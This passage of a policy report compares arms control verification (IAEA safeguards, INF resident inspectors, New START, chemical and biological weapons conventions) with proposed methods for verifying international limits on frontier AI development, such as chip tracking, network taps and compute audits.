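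Inspecting even ten missiles a year can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a country has 400 deployed missiles and secretly puts extra warheads on 40 of them. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 40 within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and a chance of over 99% within five years. If the country cheats on only eight missiles, the chances fall to 18% and 64%. In the first example of the compliance condition, deterrence required a 22% chance of detection per period, so this sampling would deter the larger violation but not quite the smaller one. Governments often accept this gap because a few extra warheads would hardly change the military balance.

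An inspection on suspicion is a visit to a place outside the routine programme, usually made because an intelligence service has noticed something odd there. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty allowed short-notice inspections of suspect activities, while New START limited inspectors to sites the host had declared.

The last step is to judge the evidence. Under New START, the United States and Russia each judged it for themselves and took disputes to a joint commission. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the commission decided by consensus, so an accused party could block any finding against it. In the nuclear non-proliferation system, a board of 35 states judges compliance and can refer a case to the UN Security Council.

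### Correct declarations and complete ones

A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the listed places and counting what is there. To check completeness, they have to search unlisted places, which in a large country could be almost anywhere.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert civilian nuclear material to make bombs. "No diversion" is about as vague as "no racing" until someone decides how much material matters and how soon inspectors should notice a loss. The IAEA has a number for each. For the amount, it uses the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For the timing, it uses the conversion time, which is how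 long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
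| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors aim to establish that nobody has removed a significant quantity from a facility, either at once or in small amounts over an accounting period. Conversion times help determine how often they check, so they check a store of plutonium metal far more often than a store of low-enriched uranium. They need to discover a loss before the state has built its bomb, which is the same idea as timely discovery in Gan's model of an AI pause.

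Both numbers rest on judgement. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and critics have long argued that 8 kg is too high. The goal is also hard to meet at plants that handle plutonium in bulk. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone would not reveal a slow theft there, which is one reason inspectors also use cameras and seals.

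Iraq avoided these controls by leaving parts of its nuclear programme off its declaration. IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret uranium enrichment programme. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, where the agency had been checking the declared fuel. Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that Iraq had come very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the war and had also hidden the extent of its progress from American intelligence.

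The IAEA's agreements already covered all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not, but its inspectors had concentrated on declared sites. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct, partly under its existing powers and partly under new ones that states would have to grant. The Model Additional Protocol of 1997 set out these new powers. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines and some of its nuclear waste, among other things, and must let inspectors into more places. Inspectors can also take environmental samples, such as dust from a wall, which may contain traces of enriched uranium.

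If inspectors search thoroughly and find no sign of diversion or undeclared activity anywhere in a state with the protocol in force, the agency can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The agency accepts that this conclusion cannot give absolute assurance.

States can refuse the protocol, and Iran had not signed it when an opposition group exposed its secret nuclear work in 2002. States may also withdraw material from safeguards for certain military uses, such as powering naval vessels, if they inform the agency and make an arrangement with it. States would probably ask for a similar exception to the draft AI clause, and the naval example shows that a treaty can grant an exception while still requiring states to disclose that they are using it.

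### Resident inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors began by visiting the declared sites, 31 on the American side and 133 on the Soviet side, to check the initial data. Each country could then make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Over the 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all types, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

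The hardest problem was at Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km from Moscow. Its factory had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, from an official history of the inspections, reports that the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20, but satellites could not see these differences when the missiles were in their canisters.

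Up to 30 Americans lived beside the factory and watched its gates around the clock. They weighed and measured every railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile, and used an imaging device to see the length and diameter of the missile inside. Eight times a year they could also choose a canister and have it opened. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the factory. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The United States was not making a look-alike missile but offered the site for reciprocity.

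This arrangement worked because the inspectors only had to determine whether an SS-20 was leaving the factory, which they could do without learning how the SS-25 worked. It also depended on missiles being large objects that had to leave through a gate. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the treaty remained in force without them until it collapsed in 2019.

Resident inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for some years longer under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* reports that the Bush administration agreed to end the monitoring and that Russia later rejected American efforts to restore it. The 48-hour notice under New START replaced the monitoring.

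### New START without inspectors

In New START's first year, the United States and Russia each made all 18 inspections the treaty permitted, according to the State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By 2021 they had made 328 between them and exchanged 21,727 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. That total of 328 equals the full quota for nine years plus the two inspections each side made in 2020 before Covid-19 stopped them.

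The inspections never resumed. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia barred American inspectors in August 2022, complaining that its own inspectors lacked equal access, and called off a meeting of the joint commission that November. In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections. On 21 February Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty but would stay within its limits. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and in June revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

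Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that, without inspections, the US State Department could no longer verify the number of deployed Russian warheads precisely. The department still judged that Russia had probably finished the year below the limit, and that any excess in earlier months had been too small to matter militarily. Satellites and years of earlier data were apparently enough to rule out a large violation, but not a small one.

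In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* cited an estimate that Russia had not significantly exceeded the limits. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and that there was no dialogue with Russia. Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

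Verification therefore stopped three years before the limits ended. Russia halted it for political reasons connected with the war in Ukraine, not because the inspections had failed technically, and the treaty gave the United States no way to force Russia to readmit inspectors.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The 193 members of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention cannot easily inspect each other the way two governments can, so they rely on a permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has about 100 inspectors. Its inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members declared, the last of which were American weapons destroyed in July 2023. In the treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, international inspectors appear about ten times as often in agreements with many parties as in those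 with two.

Under the convention, any member can request a challenge inspection for undeclared weapons anywhere on another member's territory. Wasil and colleagues note that inspectors can set out at 12 hours' notice and that the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote against it. The host can, however, delay access to the site for up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country and can cover sensitive equipment.

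No member is known to have used this inspection right in almost three decades, although on paper it is one of the strongest in any treaty. A state that makes an accusation may have to reveal how it knows, and could lose its source as a result. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused appears innocent, perhaps because it used those 108 hours to hide the evidence. The accusation may also anger a powerful ally of the accused. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this last reason is important and propose that certain anomalies trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. Members have dealt with real suspicions, above all about Syria, in other ways.

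The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. Its members share some information voluntarily and are supposed to settle suspicions through consultation. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, which defectors revealed. Negotiators later tried to add a verification system, but the United States rejected the proposal because it was concerned about its companies' confidential information. The concern had some basis, because a factory that makes vaccines has much the same equipment as one that makes weapons, so inspectors would have to look closely at processes that companies want to keep secret.

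Iraq's case gives some reason to doubt that inspectors would have caught the Soviet programme. In the early 1990s, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme from inspectors with far stronger powers than any treaty grants. According to Coe and Vaynman, the inspectors discovered it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspections might still have made the Soviet programme smaller or slower, because the Soviets would have had to hide it from inspectors.

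### Why states refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely accept inspections because inspectors also see things they did not come to check. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles, for example, may also show the other side how best to attack the base. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain why inspections are rare, they argue, because a state could prove its good faith by letting the other side look wherever it liked.

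In their model, one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period a secret programme succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't succeeded yet, monitoring exposes it with probability τ. S is the value that a deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the new weapons would gain the cheater compared with being caught and punished, k is the cost of the programme, and d is the discount factor, as before. The monitored state can be relied on to comply if

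d·[λ + τ·(1−λ)]·S ≥ d·λ·G − k.

The left side is what the cheater expects to lose, since either success or discovery ends the deal. The right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of d = 0.9, S = 10, G = 40, k = 1 and λ = 0.1, monitoring must have at least a 21% chance of exposing the programme in each period. If λ alone rises to 0.2, the minimum rises to 61%. A state that could build the weapon faster therefore has to accept much closer monitoring.

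This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible when openness does the monitored state no harm, however large the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring reveals the programme as soon as it starts, so the cheater is no better off than if the two sides had never made a deal. In the earlier example, even perfect monitoring could not deter cheating when the gain was large, because the cheater enjoyed that gain for a full period before the other side responded.

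The evidence comes from three contests that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could see a battleship under construction. Governments could miss small excesses in tonnage, like those in the Japanese cruisers, but thought them marginal. This did not work for aircraft, because a factory could switch from civilian planes to bombers. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". The powers never agreed on limits for air or land forces.

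The INF negotiations provide the best test because the same two countries first failed and then succeeded. In the early 1980s the United States demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into plants working on stealth technology. After 1986 the Americans proposed a narrower system, which led to inspectors being stationed at the gates of the Votkinsk missile plant. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, decided that their generals' secrecy had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power. The two countries reached agreement within two years. The inspection design was not the only change, however, because Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power and wanted better relations with the West.

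Iraq is a more disputable case. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it kept obstructing inspectors, above all at Saddam's palaces and at the security office that both hid weapons and guarded him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had not put Saddam's security at risk, Iraq would have opened up fully and both sides would have avoided the 2003 war. But inspectors who returned in late 2002 had access to the palaces and found no active programme, and the United States still invaded. Iraq gave this access under threat of invasion, which may have been too late to build trust, or perhaps no inspection would have satisfied a government that wanted Saddam gone.

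Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspectorate could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state complies. This works if both sides trust the inspectorate, which became harder after the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensors can also help, as when satellites made the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible. Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive sites from close monitoring. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases. Critics called that a loophole, but on Coe and Vaynman's argument, Iran might have refused any agreement without it.

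### Scoring verification

Do states at least demand stronger checks on more dangerous weapons? Wilfred Wan and four co-authors tried to measure this at a two-day research sprint in April 2026, using a database of agreements from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on six features:

- how many verification mechanisms the agreement has
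- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections follow automatically or the inspected state can delay or reject them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access each have a weight of 2.0, while automatic inspections and coverage each have 1.5. The last two features count for less because Wan and colleagues consider them part of the surrounding institutions. Readers can adjust the weights in an online tool to see how the rankings change.

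| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| First Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 48.82 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But there were many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored very low although it covers extremely dangerous weapons, while Open Skies, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory, scored above the high-risk average. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these cases better than danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand strict checks and a similar ability to insist on them,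 which is rare in large groups of states.

The scores are useful for rough comparisons. The team chose the weights itself, and most of the few high-scoring agreements are between the same two countries. The scores also measure what an agreement provides for, whether or not the parties carry it out. New START scores 56.84 even though no inspections took place in its last five years and ten months, and an inspection right would raise a treaty's score even if nobody dared to use it.

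### What treaty comparisons cannot show

States choose how much inspection to accept, so Downs and colleagues' objection to compliance records also applies to verification. The states that accept inspectors may be those that have little to hide and would have complied anyway. The American–Soviet treaties' high scores and fairly good record therefore do not by themselves show that strict verification makes states comply.

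The same selection affects the treaties that succeeded without inspections. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, and that the 1970s limits on missile launchers relied on each side's own intelligence. These successes don't show that inspections are unnecessary. The launcher limits needed none because silos were visible to satellites, and Lamberth and Scharre argue that states mostly manage to control weapons of modest military value. Few successful treaties have limited something both valuable and easy to hide, as frontier AI may be.

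The comparison omits treaties that were never concluded, because a database of agreements cannot include them. The failed talks on air forces between the wars are as informative as the naval treaties. Domestic politics may also distort the comparison. Vaynman's 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between rivals possible. If a new leader brings about both a treaty with intrusive inspections and a period of better behaviour, researchers may wrongly credit the inspections for the improvement.

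The record of compliance is unreliable because it omits undiscovered violations. A treaty with weak checks can look well kept for years, as the Biological Weapons Convention did to many observers until Soviet defectors revealed violations. Strict checks can make a treaty look worse because they uncover more violations, including minor ones.

Changes within a single treaty are better evidence, because the parties and the limits stay the same. When inspections under New START stopped, the United States no longer knew precisely how many warheads Russia had deployed. That loss is a fair measure of what the inspections had contributed. It is much harder to tell whether they had also restrained Russia, since Russia apparently stayed close to the limit without them.

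## How limits on AI development could be checked

The American inspectors at Votkinsk could do their main check by measuring what left the factory. Developers can send a finished AI model over a cable, so inspectors would have to look at how they make it. Training a frontier model usually takes thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and months of work by a large staff, and a government would struggle to hide all of that.

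### What outsiders can see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to track because so few companies can make them. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes most of those chips. An inspectorate that counted chips as they left the factories and tracked them to their buyers would know roughly how much computing power each country had.

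Data centres are also hard to hide. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draws 1.4 kilowatts, a cluster of 29,000 chips uses about 40 megawatts, as much as some 30,000 American homes. But inspectors cannot tell from a satellite image or an electricity bill whether the computers inside are training a model or serving web pages. Many developers rent their computing power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a building's owner does not always control the work done there. Anthropic rents some from Google, so counting chips by owner would overstate what Google's own researchers can use and understate what Anthropic can use.

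Inspectors could learn more if developers cooperated. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), they could confirm, now or in the near future, how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how it is split between training and inference (running a finished model). They could also check where training data came from and whether a developer followed its own safety procedures.

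Other parts of AI development are much harder to observe. A better algorithm may be a few pages of code, or an idea in a researcher's head. A thief can copy a model's weights onto ordinary storage drives and carry them away, leaving no sign of the theft on the original. Inspectors would also struggle to tell what a computation is for, because the same chips do the same kinds of arithmetic for a medical model and a military one. Testing the products a company sells would not reveal models that it uses only internally.

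### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how rival states might deal with these difficulties. The paper, written largely at the research organisation RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and earlier research. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because checks on anything smaller would intrude on ordinary businesses and even home computers.

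As in nuclear safeguards, verification would start with declarations. Developers and cloud companies would declare the large clusters they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have four tasks:

- confirm that each declared computation took place as described
- test whether the declared models, data and code follow the rules
- rule out undeclared large computations in known data centres
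- rule out secret data centres and large scattered collections of chips

A careful cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of their tasks but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, the system has about a 30% chance of catching that cheater. That might be enough to deter cheating for a small gain but not for a large one.

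Baker and colleagues describe six sets of methods, which they call layers. Each layer could in principle do all four tasks alone, so each layer that states add backs up the others.

| Layer | Evidence | What it can establish | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that chips make of their own work | Which code and data produced a model or an answer | Early versions exist but are probably insecure | Models, code and data, if the security fails |
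| Network taps | Samples of data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Needs new devices and methods of analysis | Parts of models and users' data |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar readings, plus partial re-runs of declared work | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs sensors and solutions to open technical problems | How busy the site is; models and data during re-runs |
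| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready | Whatever the person reports |
| Interviews | Staff members' answers, compared for inconsistencies | Any violation that staff know about | Nearly ready | Whatever staff let slip |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages and hacking | Any violation, though third parties can rarely check the evidence | Already in use | No agreed limit |

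The security features in chips would provide the most complete information. One, secure boot, lets a chip run only approved system software, which could include software that records the chip's work. Another, Confidential Computing, lets two parties agree on a program, feed it encrypted data and receive only the result. An inspector could then learn that a model had passed a safety test without seeing the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology.

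A hostile state could probably defeat the present versions. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China might also refuse to trust a security feature designed by an American company, however well it worked.

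Some chip designs would enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it, by blocking forbidden work. But whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses that power.

Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because they are separate from the AI chips. Both sides can examine a simple device, and a data centre can add it without replacing its chips. Sensors work a little like the accounting at a plutonium plant. Suppose inspectors estimate from power readings that a cluster did 100 units of work in a month. They re-run random pieces of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides guard, find that the results match, and calculate that the declared jobs needed 97 units. They must then decide whether the other three units were waste, measurement error or a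 secret project.

To detect hidden data centres, inspectors could track a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, checking where each chip is and who owns it.

Methods that rely on people need the least new technology and have a good record. Defectors exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme and most of Iraq's. But nobody can calculate the chance that an insider will talk, which depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and what their government does to informers. A secret project with 20 staff chosen for their loyalty would be much less likely to be exposed than one with 500 ordinary employees.

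Baker and colleagues are optimistic about the long run. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they think cheaters could probably get around the chips and devices until researchers make substantial progress. If they are right, an agreement signed soon would depend mostly on inspectors, informers and spies.

### Inspectors in place of unfinished technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. Scher and Thiergart test this claim on three goals: locating chips, showing that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that a model's safety test results are genuine. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that building powerful AI under present conditions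 would most likely kill everyone.

The claim is most convincing for locating chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed, and they could start almost immediately. The high-technology alternative is a chip that proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server receives the reply within two milliseconds of sending its signal, the reply must have come from less than 300 km away. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could make another device answer in its place.

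Showing that no large training run is under way is harder, but inspectors' access to the site still helps. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions in text does. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. The owner could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model across groups. Inspectors could check this by examining the cables, without seeing any code.

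Developers are learning to train models across distant sites, which makes limits harder to check. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites. MIRI's *Summary*, which updates their report for 2026, notes a growing market for chips specialised in inference. Those chips would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might use them anyway, so MIRI would prefer chips designed to be unable to train models.

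Inspectors' access to developers' sites helps least with safety tests. An inspector on site can help confirm that the model being tested is the one the developer actually uses, but access can't make a poor test informative, and MIRI thinks AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. The draft clause on waiting periods has the same weakness because it relies on an agreed index of test scores.

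States have also refused physical access more often than anything else in arms control talks. Using inspectors instead of secure chips therefore makes verification easier to engineer but harder to negotiate. Scher and Thiergart accept this and assume substantial political will from the start. The access their simplest proposals require is relatively harmless, because an inspector learns far less from counting chips and cables than from reading code.

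The political route may be the only quick one. Most of the mechanisms were judged to need years of research, although engineers might be able to design and test one monitoring processor that could be attached to existing chips in under two years.

### A system for parties that do not trust each other

A more recent proposal tries to remove the need for any chip that both sides trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is a working draft by the researcher Naci Cankaya, which MIRI has also posted as a working paper. Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which each side is a government working with all its companies, one trying to cheat and the other trying to steal its secrets. Verification would work as follows:

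1. Simple devices in the data centre copy the data moving through its network and calculate a hash of each piece. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data says.
2. The inspecting side receives only the signed hashes, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The inspecting side picks some hashes at random, and the owner must bring the matching data into a sealed room with no outside connection. Altered data would no longer match its hash.
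4. Computers in the room check the data against the agreed rules and may repeat the computation. Only a short verdict in an agreed format leaves.

Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If 1% of a data centre's work breaks the rules, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one example (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), however large the data centre is. A cheater would also have to avoid detection every day, because inspectors need to catch only one violation. But sampling can't detect work on chips without taps, so someone would still have to search for hidden data centres.

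Cankaya wants to use existing components so that installation takes weeks or months, and hopes to keep the cost below 10%, and ideally below 1%, of the price of the monitored hardware. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would protect the equipment. Each side would rely on chips made in its own country and compare its results with the other's.

False alarms could wreck such a system. A hash may fail to match because someone cheated, because the software has a bug, or because a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory. Excusing every mismatch as a fault gives cheaters a ready explanation, but the agreement collapses if inspectors treat them all as breaches. Cankaya proposes learning the common errors through testing and agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly detailed investigations.

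Nobody has yet tested the complete system. The draft is version 0.2, and Cankaya asks readers to point out mistakes and describes its account of possible attacks as under-developed. The system suits inference better than training. An inspector can repeat a single answer on a few computers, but in training thousands of chips depend on one another's results, so repeating even a small piece may require much of the data centre.

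### Auditing a developer's use of its computers

Companies that agree to slow down under their own country's laws need less protection from one another than hostile states do, so an outside auditor they all accept could inspect their records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every form of pacing depends on such an audit, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computers to break any rule.

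The draft clause on waiting periods, for example, does not limit compute, but to enforce it an auditor would have to know which models were running across all the company's computers. The auditor would also have to distinguish internal research from customers' use, and check that the company was not doing its research through a customer's account.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed plan for this audit on 17 November. It has four steps.

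1. **Logging.** The company records every job on its computers in a database, with the number of GPU-hours it used (one GPU, the usual type of AI chip, working for one hour). The entry also shows who ran the job, when, and on what type of chip. Depending on the job, it lists the model, the code or the data. If an AI agent started the job, the entry identifies the agent.
2. **Classification.** The company converts different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of its capacity was idle. People and AI systems then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety.
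3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its method, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classified as something other than capabilities work.
4. **Outside audit.** An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an invented company before and after it slows down.

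| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Systems that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities work falls from 66% to 20% in total, but the company keeps all its computers busy and serves far more customers, so slowing down does not have to ruin it financially. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build ever better successors, by about a year. They do not think a year would be enough to make AI safe, and would use it to set up a more lasting system. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

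#### What an error of 6% would mean

Dean and Larsen do not think the four steps alone are robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to keep racing would have strong reasons to cheat. They believe auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

That would matter a good deal if the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, because a company that reported using 15% for capabilities work could really be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap allows. It would hardly matter if the 6% is a share of the reported figure, since the company might then really be using 15.9%. A regulator would be wise to plan for the larger number, since mislabelled work could be in any part of the total.

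Even with the larger error, the audit could easily show whether a company had cut capabilities work from 66% to 20%. It would be much less useful for enforcing a tight cap. To be sure that the true share stayed within 15%, a regulator would have to limit the reported share to 9%, so an honest company would lose two-fifths of its allowance.

The audit could not rule out a single forbidden training run either. In a company with a million chips, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about 48 days if each did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. So this kind of audit fits a limit on the overall pace of research better than a ban on any one large model.

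The errors arise mainly when a company classifies work wrongly, whether by mistake or on purpose, or leaves some of its computing out of the records, including work it does on other companies' machines. The rules for counting are also unsettled. Casper, Bailey and Schreier find in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in measuring compute create loopholes in laws with compute thresholds, and they propose seven principles for closing them. Dean and Larsen also worry about dishonest executives and staff who deceive them. They would therefore like the figures to appear in financial disclosures or another document in which false statements bring real liability. That might at least make a chief executive check the figures before signing.

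Part of the plan is close to current practice, since Anthropic already publishes measurements of how it allocates its compute.

### What checking gives away

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how secrecy limits even a friendly inspection. Anthropic gave METR extensive access so that it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement. A foreign government would be unlikely to accept that arrangement, and Anthropic would be even less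 likely to show a foreign government what it showed METR.

In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that this problem can make itself worse. He begins with the early 1963 negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests, in which the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but the two numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a seismological finding. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspections.

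Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China must each declare any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. A government that fears spying will restrict the data it provides, which leaves its rival less sure that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the first government's fear of spying.

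Better technology does not necessarily solve this problem, because AI systems that are good at detecting a secret training run are also good at extracting secrets from routine reports. A series of reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's data centres are. AI systems built a few years later could learn still more from the stored data. Cankaya's design reduces this danger because hashes do not reveal the data they are computed from, but their number and timing might still show when a data centre is busy.

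Daley mainly proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether the inspected side is complying, and that let that side check what the inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state. He also wants scientists from the two countries to start testing systems together before negotiators take fixed positions. A group of scientists did this over two decades for the nuclear test ban, but Daley thinks AI needs much shorter cycles.

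This vicious circle is plausible but not inevitable. The superpowers escaped a similar one in the 1980s by narrowing what inspectors could see. Escape would be hardest if one country expected a lasting advantage from winning the race. Daley concedes that his agreement would have little appeal for that country, because even the warning it gives would help the rival.

Speed matters as much as secrecy, because once a developer has trained a forbidden model, it can copy the weights, and inspectors cannot be sure of finding every copy. If inspectors read the logs every six months, a 100-day training run could start and finish between visits. With reports every two weeks, they could notice it about one-seventh of the way through, if they interpreted the reports correctly. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, and a quick procedure for challenging anything suspicious.

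### How far the nuclear comparison holds

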